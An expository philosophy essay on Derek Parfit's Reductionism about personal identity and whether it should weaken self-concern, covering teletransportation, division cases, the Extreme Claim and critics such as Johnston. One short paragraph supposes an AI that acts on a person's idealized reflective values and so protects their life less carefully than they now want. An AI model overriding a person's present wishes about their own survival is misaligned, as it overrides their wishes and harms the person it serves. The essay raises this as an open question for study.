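# Reductionism about personal identity and whether reflection should weaken self-concern

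## Reductionism, self-concern and changes of value

Reductionism about personal identity is the view that a person's identity over time just consists in physical and psychological connections. For a Reductionist, facts about a brain and body and about memories, intentions and traits make a woman of seventy the same person as a certain child. Someone who knew all those facts would have nothing left to learn about whether she and the child are one person. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave the view its best-known modern defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He also reported that coming to believe it had made him less concerned about the rest of his own life and about his death, and more concerned about the lives of others.

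### Self-concern

Self-concern is the special concern people have for their own future, including fear of their own death, beyond what they feel for a stranger's. A patient awaiting an operation dreads it in a way that they don't dread the operation of the patient in the next bed. A woman of thirty saves for her own old age, though people who are already old could use the money now. Most people react very differently to learning that they will die within the year than to learning that a stranger of the same age will.

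Self-concern gets its peculiar quality from anticipation, which is looking ahead to an experience as one's own. Parfit remarks that he might be more distressed to learn that someone he loved would soon suffer great pain than to learn that he would, but he would not anticipate the other person's pain. Self-concern is therefore not simply a matter of how much one minds. It also differs from selfishness, since even a very generous person can dread the dentist.

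Philosophers often call self-concern "special prudential concern". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) states the natural assumption that I am justified in having this concern for a future person only if that person will be me. On this assumption, whether my concern is justified depends largely on what it takes for a future person to be me.

### Persons, nations and clubs

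"The same" has two senses. Two white billiard balls that are exactly alike are qualitatively identical, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two things rather than one. If I paint one of them red, it is still numerically the same ball, though its qualities have changed. People blur the two senses when they say that a man is "not the same person" since his accident and mean that he has changed. Self-concern follows numerical identity. A man may expect marriage to make him a different person, but as Parfit observes, this does not mean that marrying would be the same as dying.

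The dispute is over what numerical identity consists in for persons, not how anyone finds out about it. Fingerprints can tell the police who someone is, for example, but nobody thinks that being the same person consists in having the same fingerprints. Non-Reductionists believe that who someone is involves a further fact, beyond all the physical and psychological connections. Usually they have in mind a soul, or the purely mental ego that Descartes took himself to be, though some believe in the further fact without believing in any such separate thing. Reductionists deny that there is such a fact. Some of them hold that identity consists in the survival of enough of a living brain, and others that it consists in psychological links, but they disagree only about imaginary cases.

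According to Parfit's Reductionism, persons exist, have thoughts and do things, but their existence involves nothing beyond brains, bodies and a series of connected events. Parfit compares persons with nations. France exists, unlike the fictional Ruritania, but hardly anyone thinks that France is something apart from its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Most of us are therefore already Reductionists about nations, and Parfit thinks we should be Reductionists about ourselves too. This comparison is the best protection against the easy mistake of taking Reductionism to claim that persons are unreal.

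Suppose a club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club, or founded another exactly like it? The old club's rules might settle this. If they do not, the question may have no answer, even if we know everything that happened. Parfit calls such a question empty, because both answers would describe the same events.

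Nobody is troubled that the question about the club is empty. But if persons are like clubs, the question "Am I about to die?" is also empty in some conceivable cases. Parfit invents several, involving surgeons and duplicating machines. Most people feel sure that the question could never be empty, and think that any future person must be either them or someone else. Parfit takes this conviction as a sign that most of us believe in the further fact without realizing it, and he admits that he never fully lost the conviction himself.

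### Connectedness, continuity and Relation R

Parfit's earlier essay *Later selves and moral principles* describes a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. The man is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

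Psychological connectedness is the holding of direct psychological links between a person at different times, and it comes in degrees. The morning after the young socialist signs, he remembers signing, still has the intention he formed, and has the same convictions and temperament. Each of these is a direct link to the man of the day before, and over a single day there may be thousands. By sixty, he perhaps has a dim memory of the evening of the promise, but he has lost his old politics and the intention with them, so he is only weakly connected to the young socialist.

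Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Parfit counts connectedness as strong if the number of direct links over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. The threshold is deliberately rough because no one could say precisely how many links are enough. The man of sixty is strongly connected to himself as he was yesterday, and yesterday he was strongly connected to himself as he was the day before, and so on back to the signing. He is therefore fully continuous with the young man who signed, even though he is barely connected to him.

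Both notions are needed because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), but strong connectedness is not. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid illustrated this with a story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An officer who captures an enemy standard at forty can remember stealing apples when he was ten. At eighty, now a general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten stealing the apples. If direct memory made people identical, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. Chains of memory remove this contradiction, so a Reductionist who wants a psychological account of identity has to base it on continuity.

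Relation R is Parfit's name for psychological connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause. The definition includes the cause because an apparent psychological connection may not be a real one. For example, a climber's companion shouts something just before a fall that knocks the climber out. The companion later tells him what the words were, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing them. Although he did hear them, his apparent memory comes from being told, so it is not a memory of the shout. Some Reductionists insist on the normal cause, which includes the survival of the same brain. Parfit holds that any cause will do for the purposes of survival.

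His central claim is that Relation R, not identity as such, is what matters in survival. If a person has reason to care specially about some future person, Relation R supplies the reason. How much weight each part of the relation should have is less clear. Parfit at first ranks connectedness above continuity "both in theory and in practice", but later, when he addresses the question directly, he assumes that neither matters more. The weighting makes a large difference in the Russian's case. He has survived to sixty as completely as anyone could if we judge by continuity alone, but only in part if we judge by connectedness, and his wife might then reasonably think of the landowner as a later self of the man she married.

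### Forerunners

Much of this is old, and Parfit closes his book with a page or two of Buddhist texts. In one, a monk tells a king that "Nagasena" is only a name, since no person can be found. Another compares a sentient being to a carriage, a name given to a set of wooden parts. Some of these lines seem to go further than Parfit, who insists that persons exist, but the carriage comparison is close to his own comparison of persons to nations. He was relieved that the Buddha agreed with him, because he wanted his view to be true of everyone and not merely one line of thought in modern Europe and America.

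In Europe the argument starts with John Locke, who held in the 1690s that a person extends as far as his consciousness does, whatever body or soul it is attached to. Locke thought concern follows consciousness. He wrote that if his consciousness went with a severed little finger, the finger would be the same self that was concerned for the whole body yesterday.

Bishop Joseph Butler, in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), replied that consciousness of being the same person presupposes that one is the same person, and so cannot make it true. Some writers had pushed Locke's remarks to the point where the self "lives and dies, begins and ends, continually". If they were right, Butler argued, today's person would have no more stake in what happens to tomorrow's person than in what happens to anybody else. He offered this as a refutation, because he thought nobody in his wits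 could change how he looked after his health or his affairs on the suspicion that someone else would be there tomorrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this misreads Locke, who asked only that memory relate the earlier person to the later one, and such a relation can hold across many separate moments of consciousness. Parfit calls the modern form of Butler's inference the Extreme Claim: if Reductionism is true, we have no reason for special concern about our own futures.

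The political comparison comes from David Hume, who likened the soul to a republic or commonwealth. Hume's philosophical reflections made him deeply gloomy, and he recovered by dining and playing backgammon. Parfit found his own reflections cheering. He attributes the difference to the total scepticism that Hume's arguments supported, of which the doctrine of the self was only one part.

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, raised a challenge for egoists in *Methods of Ethics*. An egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of another. Sidgwick answers that one may equally ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. If, as Hume thought, the permanent "I" is a fiction and there is only a series of feelings, why should one part of the series care more about another part of the same series than about any other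 series? Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, puts the same challenge in terms of momentary selves. The self who is deliberating now asks why they should make sacrifices for the selves who will replace them. It is hard to see how an egoist can dismiss that question as silly while still asking his own.

### Three questions

Butler's refutation conflates a prediction that no sane person could live by the view he is attacking with a judgment that living by it would be absurd. These claims need separate treatment, and there is also a third issue that he had no reason to raise.

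Whether accepting Reductionism changes self-concern is a psychological question that only evidence can answer. One piece of evidence is Parfit's report of his own case, in which the change was modest. He remained far more concerned about himself than about any stranger, and news that he would later be in great pain would still have distressed him greatly. He adds that the effects on other people may differ.

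Whether Reductionism should change self-concern depends on whether the reasons for special concern disappear along with the further fact. A survey cannot settle this, because everyone might go on dreading their own pain without good reason, and someone might stop dreading it because of a drug or a bad argument. Parfit concluded that one can defensibly hold either that Relation R gives us a reason for special concern (his Moderate Claim) or that it does not.

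*If self-concern does change, is the change a discovery or a loss?* Someone who thinks the matter through and ends up caring less about dying may have discovered that part of their fear rested on a mistake. Or the thinking may have worn away something they valued, as a long career can wear away a person's ideals. If Parfit is right that reason permits either answer to the previous question, a person whose concern has faded cannot treat the argument alone as proof that the old concern was an error. Being pleased with the change doesn't help much either. Parfit welcomed the effect on himself, but he judged it by the concerns he had left after the change. The Russian landowner may also be pleased with how he has changed, even though his younger self asked his wife in advance not to listen to him if he did.

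A common way to settle such matters is to treat what a person would value after idealized reflection, with more information, time and clarity, as what they really value. Sidgwick considered a version of this, on which a man's good is what he would now want if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. He rejected it because an irrational desire might pass the test. Parfit illustrates this with John Rawls's example of a man who knows he could do important work in mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. Self-concern raises the opposite worry, that reflection might weaken a desire most people regard as sound.

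This matters for any AI meant to act on a person's extrapolated volition, or what the person would want after idealized reflection. If reflection would make someone care less about their own survival, the AI might protect their life less carefully than they now want. Whether it would be correcting a mistake or overriding a value depends on whether the change is a discovery or a loss.

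## Parfit's argument from Reductionism to weaker self-concern

Parfit argues that personal identity is not what matters in survival, and asks how much reason for self-concern remains if Relation R matters instead. In ordinary life, identity and Relation R go together, since the only future person to whom I bear Relation R is me. Parfit therefore uses imaginary cases to separate them. W. V. Quine distrusted this method because he doubted that our words have a settled meaning in situations nobody has needed to describe. Parfit replies that most people respond to the cases with strong beliefs about themselves, not about words.

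### Teletransportation

Parfit imagines a man who steps into a cubicle on Earth and presses a button. A scanner destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell, then sends the record to Mars by radio. A machine there builds an exactly similar body out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars, called the Replica, remembers pressing the button and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think the traveller has made a very fast journey, while others think he has died and the Replica is someone else who is exactly like him.

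In the Branch-Line Case, a newer scanner leaves the traveller's body whole but damages his heart, so he will die within a few days. He talks over a video link to his Replica on Mars, who promises to care for his family and finish his book. Parfit thinks the traveller's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival. It is natural to think they are nearly as bad as ordinary death, because it is hard to believe that two men having a conversation are one person.

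Parfit defends this by comparing the case to taking certain real sleeping pills, which wipe out all memory of the last half-hour or so before sleep. He had taken such pills, and once found under his razor a letter to himself that he could not remember writing. During that half-hour, he could pass on his decisions to the man who would wake up only by writing them down, much as the dying traveller can talk to his Replica only by video link. Yet nobody thinks that falling asleep after taking such a pill is like dying. The comparison holds only for short overlaps, and Parfit agrees that a Replica who had already lived his own life for forty years would be a much poorer substitute for survival.

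Someone who is sure that the Replica is only a copy can admit all this and still refuse to press the button. Parfit tries to weaken that certainty with imagined cases of surgery.

### The Combined Spectrum

Bernard Williams imagined being told that he would be tortured, and that before the torture someone would replace his memories and character with another person's. He thought the second piece of news would do little to calm him. If his fear makes sense, he would still be there to be tortured, so a person can survive losing every psychological connection. Parfit breaks the operation into small steps. A surgeon flips a series of switches, each of which replaces a few of the patient's memories with a few of Napoleon's. No single switch seems able to end a person's existence, so the patient seems to survive them all.

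But the same reasoning applies to bodies. Surgeons might replace 1 per cent of the patient's cells with exact duplicates, or 50 per cent, or all of them. No percentage seems to mark the point where he dies, so it seems he could survive the replacement of his whole body too. If we accept both conclusions, a person needs neither his mind nor his body to survive.

The Combined Spectrum rules out this reply. In this range of cases, surgeons replace more and more of the patient's cells with cells modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. At the near end they do nothing. A little further along, the person who wakes up enjoys acting and has a few apparent memories of Garbo's life. At the far end the surgeons destroy the patient and build a replica of Garbo. She has no connection with the patient, so nobody could think that she is him.

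Parfit finds it incredible that there is a sharp line somewhere in this range, with the patient alive on one side of it and dead on the other. Neighbouring cases differ by a few cells and one small psychological change, which seems far too little to be the difference between life and death. Nor could anyone discover where the line was, even by carrying out the operations, because what people believed about who they were would depend on how far the surgeons had gone. He concludes that in the middle of the range "Am I about to die?" is an empty question, like the question about the revived club.

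Parfit has no objection to our simply drawing a line, as a court might, but he points out that nobody could then think identity important. It would be absurd to think one operation as good as survival and the next as bad as death just because of where we chose to draw the line.

The argument assumes that memory and character depend on the brain and that people can lose them gradually. If they depended on a soul instead, surgeons might find that the patient remained entirely himself up to some point and then suddenly ceased to exist. Parfit concedes that such a result would have been evidence for the further fact, but he says we have no such evidence and plenty that memory and character depend on the brain. One can still believe in a soul that has nothing to do with memory or character, but then nobody could know whether they had the same soul as a few hours earlier. Parfit's rejection of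 the sharp line is less secure, because it rests on a judgment of plausibility and he admits that a hidden line is a coherent idea.

### My Division

The Combined Spectrum supports the claim that questions about identity can be empty. Parfit's argument that identity is not what matters relies mainly on a case he calls My Division.

Parfit starts from real operations in which surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres joining the two upper hemispheres of the brain. In tests afterwards, each hemisphere can respond to things the other is unaware of. One patient complained that when he embraced his wife, his left hand sometimes pushed her away. Parfit takes these cases to show that a stream of consciousness can divide. People have also survived strokes that disabled a whole hemisphere.

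Suppose a man is one of identical triplets, and an accident fatally injures his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. Two men wake up, and both have his character and seem to remember his life. The philosopher David Wiggins first described a case of this kind. Such an operation will probably never happen, because the lower brain doesn't divide neatly, but Parfit regards this as merely a technical obstacle.

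It is hard to say what happened to the original man. It would be odd to say that he died because both transplants worked, since he would have survived if the surgeons had transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other. He can hardly be just one of the two men, since nothing favours either of them. Saying that he is both would stretch the idea of a person too far, because the two might live at opposite ends of the Earth, meet years later on a tennis court and fail to recognize each other. Parfit thinks the best description is that the original man is neither of them. For a Reductionist, though, this is only a choice of description, and anyone who knows where the two halves went knows everything that happened.

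A more important question is how the man should feel before the division. His relation to each of the two resulting men contains everything it would have contained if the other half of his brain had been lost, and in that case he would have survived. Parfit compares a person who fears division as a kind of death to someone who refuses a drug that would double his years of life because he thinks taking it would kill him. The only difference is that, with division, the extra years run at the same time.

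Parfit uses the formula PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity, R is Relation R, and U is uniqueness, meaning that R holds between the present person and only one future person. In My Division, R holds between the present person and two future people, so U is absent and so is PI. Parfit thinks the absence of U cannot destroy most of the value of R. Whether the second transplant succeeds makes no difference to the man's relation to the first patient, and what matters most must be what that relation is like in itself. Parfit allows that U might make survival slightly better or slightly worse. He concludes that identity is not what matters, and that Relation R is what fundamentally does. The philosopher Mark Johnston has attacked this step.

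Susan Wolf objected that life with branching would be horrifying because it would disrupt some of the relationships we value most. A marriage, for example, would suddenly include two husbands. According to Sauchelli's *Personal identity*, a chapter introducing this part of Parfit's book, Parfit answered in 2007 by distinguishing prudential concern for a future from finding it desirable. The distinction is sound, since a man who expects to spend next year in prison is upset by the prospect because he has prudential concern for the prisoner. The disruption Wolf describes might make branching unattractive without making it at all like death.

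If all this is right, Teletransportation is about as good as ordinary survival. But someone who has always thought of Teletransportation as a way of dying may conclude instead that ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica. Parfit acknowledges that it will look this way to someone who used to believe in the further fact.

### The Extreme Claim and the Moderate Claim

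The pessimistic reading leads to the Extreme Claim, that if Reductionism is true, we have no reason for special concern about our own futures. Some supporters of this claim, like Butler, reject Reductionism and think the claim counts against it. Richard Swinburne holds that physical and psychological continuity have no value in themselves, so if survival involved nothing else, we ought not to mind whether we live or die. Geoffrey Madell thinks it obvious that he has reason to be concerned if the person in pain will be him, but much less obvious that he has any reason to be concerned because that person will have a certain set of memory impressions.

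Other supporters are Reductionists. John Perry thinks that I have some reason to prevent anyone's pain, but no extra reason to prevent my own unless it would interfere with my present projects. On his view, a novelist facing a painful week has a special reason to avoid it if it would keep her from finishing her book, but not simply because she will be the one who suffers. Parfit reports that Milton Wachsberg agrees.

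In *Can you be selfish without a self?*, a set of Stanford course notes, Moore and Gottlieb attribute a related but much older claim to the Buddhist writer Shantideva. Shantideva imagines someone who won't protect other people because their suffering does him no harm. His own future suffering does him no harm now either, so Shantideva asks why he guards against it. The verses are meant to make the reader more compassionate rather than more reckless.

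The Moderate Claim, which conflicts with all of them, is that Relation R still gives us a reason for special concern. *Personal Identity and Rationality* (Parfit 1982) argued that Swinburne had gone too far. Without the connections of memory and intention, nobody could act, plan or even think, so these connections must have some importance. By 1984 Parfit agreed with Wachsberg that this was a bad reply. Swinburne can agree that psychological continuity is vital to someone who also has the further fact, as petrol is vital to someone who has a car, but it doesn't follow that continuity has any value on its own.

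The earlier paper also says that, to those who believe in the further fact, it is like the sun, and the continuities are like the moon in a daytime sky. If they stop believing in it, the sun sets, and the moon may then be the brightest thing in the sky. Parfit later pointed out that Swinburne could reject this too, since night is not day. The continuities may matter more than anything else that remains and still matter too little to justify special concern for one's own future.

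A third reply is that parents have special concern for their children without being identical to them, so special concern should not need the further fact. Parfit also rejects this argument. If we ask a mother why she cares now about what will happen to her son in ten years, she may say that she will still love him then, or that he cares about his own future. Both answers assume that people have reason to care about what they or others will care about later, which the Extreme Claim puts in doubt. She also does not anticipate her son's pain as she does her own, and Parfit allows that perhaps only the further fact could justify anticipation.

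To show why he takes the Extreme Claim seriously, Parfit returns to My Division and calls the two resulting men Lefty and Righty. If the further fact did exist, and the original man were going to be Righty, Lefty would be a rival with the same memories, who might persuade the woman Righty loves that Lefty is the man she knew. Righty could reasonably hope that Lefty dies soon, and the original man could reasonably hope for this in advance, although he is fully continuous with Lefty. So a believer in the further fact can plausibly say that continuity without it gives no reason for self-concern. If he later stops believing in the further fact, he can keep this opinion and conclude that he never had such a reason, or he can decide that Relation R was a good enough reason all along. Parfit finds both positions defensible and knows of no argument that refutes either.

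Two people could therefore follow Parfit to Reductionism, make no mistake that he can identify, and reach opposite views about whether to dread their own pain. Later writers have tried to settle the disagreement. Hummel (2018), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that we can resist the Extreme Claim, either by denying that the further fact would justify concern any better or by showing that the continuities matter in themselves. The first reply challenges the assumption, which seems natural in the story about Lefty and Righty, that a bare further fact should make one man's pain my concern but not the pain of an exactly similar man.

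### Caring less about the distant future

Parfit also has an argument against the Self-interest Theory that does not depend on the Extreme Claim. The theory holds that each person has one supremely rational aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. Its central claim is the Requirement of Equal Concern, which says that a rational person cares equally about all parts of his future. He may give less weight to a distant event because it is less likely to happen, but not because it is distant. Sidgwick thought this impartiality between the parts of one's life was perhaps the most prominent element in the common notion of rationality.

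It would be easy to argue that identity involves less than we thought and therefore matters less. Parfit saw in 1982 that this achieves very little. Identity might matter less than it seemed to and still matter more than anything else, as a rich man can lose a fortune and remain the richest in town. The better argument turns on the fact that one part of Relation R comes in degrees:

1. Psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter in survival, and each gives us a reason for self-concern.
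2. Connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods.
3. When one of our reasons for caring holds to a lesser degree, it can be rational to care less.
4. So it can be rational to care less about our more distant future.

The conclusion would not follow if only continuity mattered, because continuity lasts as long as the overlapping chains do. Parfit therefore asks us to imagine losing only connectedness. Suppose I learn that in two days my only memories of past experiences will be of what happens tomorrow. The daily chain of memories will be unbroken, yet most people would be appalled by this prospect. They would also deeply regret ceasing to love everyone they now love, or losing the parts of their character they value, even if the change happened naturally.

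These examples establish that we want connectedness. The argument needs a different claim, that a future pain matters less to me if I am weakly connected to the person who will feel it, and it is less clear that the examples establish this. A woman who hears that she will lose her memories on Monday and be in agony on Tuesday seems to have two things to dread, and the first does not obviously make the second any better. Williams built his torture case on this reaction. Parfit answers that the reaction comes from our conviction that the person in agony must be either wholly me or not me at all, and that the Combined Spectrum has discredited this conviction. But then the support for the discount on future pain comes from the Combined Spectrum argument, not from how people feel about losing their memories.

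Parfit is willing to assume that it is irrational to care less about something merely because it is further off. His argument applies over decades, or to someone who expects a sudden, major change in character. It does not justify putting off the dentist from tomorrow to next month, because a person is almost as closely connected to himself next month as he is to himself tomorrow.

Parfit's colleague Shelly Kagan found a flaw in the first version of the argument, from 1982. That version relies on the general principle that we may rationally treat an important relation as mattering less where it holds less fully. The principle seems right for friendship, complicity and relevance. But a defender of equal concern can say that connectedness within an ordinary life is an exception, and simply asserting that the principle has no exceptions does not answer this objection. Parfit gives the example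 of a jar in which every marble is white except the last, where saying that all the marbles are white would not show that the last one is.

Parfit therefore dropped the general principle and claimed directly that, since connectedness is one of his two reasons for caring about his future, it cannot be irrational to care less when there will be much less of it. Sauchelli reasonably doubts whether this answers the objection, because the new claim looks more like a denial of the exception than an argument against it. Parfit had admitted that some relations have thresholds above which we may ignore differences of degree, and perhaps ordinary lives always contain enough connectedness for full concern. Even so, Parfit claimed only that discounting the distant future need not be irrational. To save the Requirement of Equal Concern, the Self-interest Theorist would have to show that it always is.

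### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that a woman must choose between 10 units of pain tomorrow and 14 units in forty years, and that she is certain to live that long. The following formula is an illustration and not Parfit's own:

Weight on a future pain = 0.5 × continuity + 0.5 × connectedness

Continuity is 1 throughout because, as Parfit (1973) put it, it is all-or-nothing in its logic. Connectedness is 0.98 tomorrow and 0.3 in forty years. Tomorrow's pain therefore has a weight of 0.5 + 0.49 = 0.99, and the later pain 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. For the Extreme Claim, suppose she gives both pains a weight of 0.1, the same as she would give a stranger's pain.

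| View | 10 units tomorrow | 14 units in forty years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal concern | 10 × 1 = 10 | 14 × 1 = 14 | Take the pain tomorrow |
| Connectedness discount | 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 | 14 × 0.65 = 9.1 | Postponing is permissible |
| Extreme Claim | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 | Take the pain tomorrow |

With these weights she may postpone the pain as long as it will not grow beyond about 15.2 units. This figure depends heavily on giving each relation a weight of one half. The equal weights reflect Parfit's assumption that neither relation matters more than the other, although he says that a question like this could not have an exact answer. If only connectedness mattered, she could let the pain grow to more than 32 units, whereas if only continuity mattered, her concern would again be equal.

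The Extreme Claim is the most radical of the three views, but it leads her to the same choice as equal concern because it lowers both weights by the same amount. Her choices among her own pains would therefore look perfectly prudent. The two views would lead to different choices only when she had to weigh her pain against somebody else's. On the Extreme Claim, she has no more reason to spare herself 10 units of pain tomorrow than to spare a stranger 10 units. With the connectedness discount, she still gives her own pain tomorrow nearly ten times the weight of a stranger's.

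### "It will be just as much me"

A Self-interest Theorist will say that the woman is making a simple mistake. On this view, she will be just as much herself at eighty as she will be tomorrow, so it is not rational for her to care less about her life at eighty.

Parfit's short answer is that this reply assumes that identity is what matters, and that My Division has shown otherwise. His longer answer grants the assumption for the sake of argument. He imagines leaving most of his money to his children and less to his cousins, who protest that they are equally his relatives. In one sense they are, since nobody is more of a relative than anybody else. But in that sense so are the birds outside his window, because they share an ancestor with him. What the cousins say is true, but too trivial to support a claim on the estate.

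The two cases differ in a way that Parfit discusses more fully in the earlier paper. We can answer the cousins by saying that some relatives are closer, but we can't answer the Self-interest Theorist by saying that some parts of the woman's future are more hers, because there is no sense in which they are. However, the relation between the woman now and the woman at a later time does vary, and if Reductionism is true, her identity over time consists in relations of this kind. Saying that she will be just as much herself at eighty is then like saying that Tudor England and Saxon England were equally England, which is no reason to think that they had equally much in common with England today.

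This answer is only as strong as the case for Reductionism. If there were a further fact about personal identity, it would hold completely at every moment of the woman's life, and the reply that the future person will be just as much her would be, as Parfit says, a profound truth.

### Imprudence as a moral wrong

Parfit describes a boy who starts to smoke, knowing and hardly caring that it may give him a painful and premature death in fifty years. According to the Self-interest Theory, the boy is irrational. If the connectedness discount is permissible, we can call him irrational only if he discounts his later life too steeply, and Parfit admits that it is hard to explain what "too steeply" means. Yet he thinks that all great imprudence deserves criticism. Calling it "imprudent" will not be enough, because once people stop thinking that imprudence is irrational, the word will merely describe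 the act, as "unchaste" does for those who see nothing wrong with unchastity.

Parfit proposes that we call great imprudence immoral instead. We could say that the boy is increasing total suffering, and that he is not excused because the suffering will be his own. In the numerical example, the woman who postpones her pain adds four units to the total, and this counts against her on an impartial morality even if her discount is rational. Or we could say that people have special obligations to their future selves, like those they have to their children or patients. He compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and cannot defend themselves against what we do now.

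Parfit accepts that treating great imprudence as morally wrong strengthens the case for paternalism, since most of us think that we have a better right to stop people from doing serious wrong than to stop them from being foolish. He says that we ought to prevent great imprudence even if this involves coercion. He adds that the usual objections to paternalism still apply, because it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes, and others often can't tell whether something is a mistake.

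The proposal also does not restore self-concern. A conscientious woman might save for her old age as she would for an elderly patient in her care, without looking forward to the comfort or dreading poverty. She would be protecting her future self out of duty, and would still lack the special concern that most people feel for themselves.

### Redescribing death

To explain why a Reductionist should mind dying less, Parfit redescribes the fact that after his death no one alive will be him. He says that there will be many later experiences, but none will be linked to his present ones by the direct connections involved in remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. Looser links will survive, since people will remember him and some will act on his advice. In his view, that is all there is to the fact that he will be dead, and he found that it seemed less bad when he put it this way.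 He likewise recommends thinking of future pain as suffering that will be related in certain ways to these present experiences, instead of saying "The person suffering will be me".

Parfit calls this a report of psychological effects, not an argument, and his own advice about descriptions suggests that it could not be anything more. In discussing whether the victim in Williams's torture case should be called "me", he warns that we must decide what matters before we choose a description, because a description can imply a view about what matters. The warning applies to death too. "I shall be dead" may imply a belief in the further fact. But "related in certain ways" understates what it refers to, which is memory, love, ambition and character. Parfit himself lists these among the things we value in people, and the phrase may make their ending sound like a small matter.

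A flat enough description will make almost anything seem less distressing. A widow could describe her husband's death as the end of certain links between earlier and later experiences. If Reductionism is true, her description would be correct, but it would hardly follow that she had been grieving too much.

The redescription becomes an argument only if we add a premise about why death is bad. Sauchelli suggests that it may console us because death no longer involves the destruction of anything metaphysically deep. This is a good reason for relief if we feared losing something deep. But if we feared losing the relations themselves, we only have a more exact description of what we will lose. Someone who accepts the Extreme Claim can say that these losses are no special concern of ours, but someone who accepts the Moderate Claim has to count them as real losses. The redescription therefore cannot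 settle the dispute between the two claims.

Moore and Gottlieb use Parfit's way of redescribing future experiences as a meditation exercise. They ask their students to think of something unpleasant that will happen to them, redescribe each unpleasant part in this way, and then say what they experienced. The exercise may well calm people, but it could do so even if Reductionism were false.

The connectedness discount provides a genuine argument, but it applies only partly to death. It allows a woman of forty to care less about the years she might have after eighty, and so to mind less now whether she dies at eighty or ninety. It gives her much less reason to be calm about dying next week, because she would also lose all the nearer years, when she would still be closely connected to her present self.

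## Objections that self-concern needs no deep self

Parfit's case for weaker self-concern assumes that most people believe in a further fact. In *A Response* (1987), Parfit suggested that giving up this belief might affect some of our emotions and moral principles. Several of his best-known critics are willing to suppose there is no further fact, but deny that self-concern ever depended on one.

The critics think self-concern is like the love of a husband who believes his marriage was made in heaven. If he stops believing in heaven, he has no reason to love his wife less, because heaven was never why he loved her. Parfit thinks self-concern is at least partly like the pride of a man who believes he descends from a duke. That man does have a reason to be less proud when he learns that someone forged the family tree.

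### Johnston and the argument from below

Mark Johnston calls his version of the objection minimalism. He holds that people often attach a metaphysical picture to what they do, but that the picture is not what justifies them in doing it. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, complains that Johnston gives little support for this general claim beyond his objections to Parfit. Some practices plainly do need their metaphysics: paying for masses to shorten a soul's time in purgatory is pointless if there are no souls. A good deal therefore depends on whether Johnston can answer Parfit's particular arguments, one of which needs no imaginary surgery at all. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), summarizes it in three steps, and Johnston named it the argument from below:

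1. Personal identity just consists in certain other facts, such as physical and psychological continuity.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can have rational or moral importance.
3. So personal identity cannot have such importance. What matters can only be one or more of the facts in which it consists.

Johnston replies that we should argue from above. Even if the continuities that make up a person's survival do not matter in themselves, they may matter because that survival matters.

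Parfit tests the two ways of arguing on a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. Her being alive just consists in her heart and other organs continuing to work. Parfit asks whether it is good for her, or for anyone, that they do. If it isn't, he concludes that it doesn't matter that she is alive. Someone arguing from above would say that it is good to be alive, and therefore good for her heart to go on beating for as long as possible. Most people who have thought about such patients will probably side with Parfit.

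Other examples favour Johnston. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, supposes that pain turns out to be the firing of C-fibres, which are like certain other nerve fibres except that they lack a fatty sheath. Nobody would think such a sheath important in itself, but we would decide it was important if it made the difference between agony and no agony. Kowalczyk concludes that Parfit needs some independent reason for thinking we must reason upwards from the parts.

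Johnston also has a more general objection, that Parfit's way of arguing would leave nothing that matters:

1. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter.
2. If physicalism is true, every fact just consists in facts about fundamental particles.
3. Facts about particles do not matter in themselves.
4. So, if physicalism is true, nothing matters.

Johnston takes this conclusion to be absurd and blames the principle at the start.

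Parfit answered by narrowing the principle to cases where the higher-level fact is merely conceptual in relation to the facts below it. Suppose I know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and someone tells me that there is therefore a copse on the hill. I have learned something about the word "copse" but nothing about the trees. The relation between a person and her particles is different, because someone could know how every particle in a woman's body was moving, and have a perfect command of English, without being able to work out everything about the woman. Parfit thinks persons are related to physical and psychological continuity as the copse is related to the trees. Hidalgo imagines an oracle who tells me everything about my own continuity over the next ten years. If I then ask whether I will survive, the oracle can only redescribe what I already know. Parfit says that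 if I cared about the answer, I would be treating language as more important than reality.

Parfit applies this to a man who is partly paralysed and whose identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft the man's head onto his brother's healthy body. On the view that a person is wherever his body is, the man would die, and the patient who woke up would be his brother, who would wrongly believe he was the man. Parfit thinks the man should still accept the operation. If "he would not survive" means only that he would have a new torso and limbs, it can't matter much, since nobody would mind a new torso if they were sure of surviving. Someone who thinks identity matters could reply that the story discredits only the bodily view of identity.

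Johnston replies that no one can establish Reductionism just by reflecting on concepts. Parfit himself said that good evidence of reincarnation would have supported the further fact. If Reductionism depends on evidence in this way, Johnston argues, the relation between identity and the continuities is not conceptual, and the narrower principle does not apply to it. Hidalgo judges that Parfit has no adequate answer.

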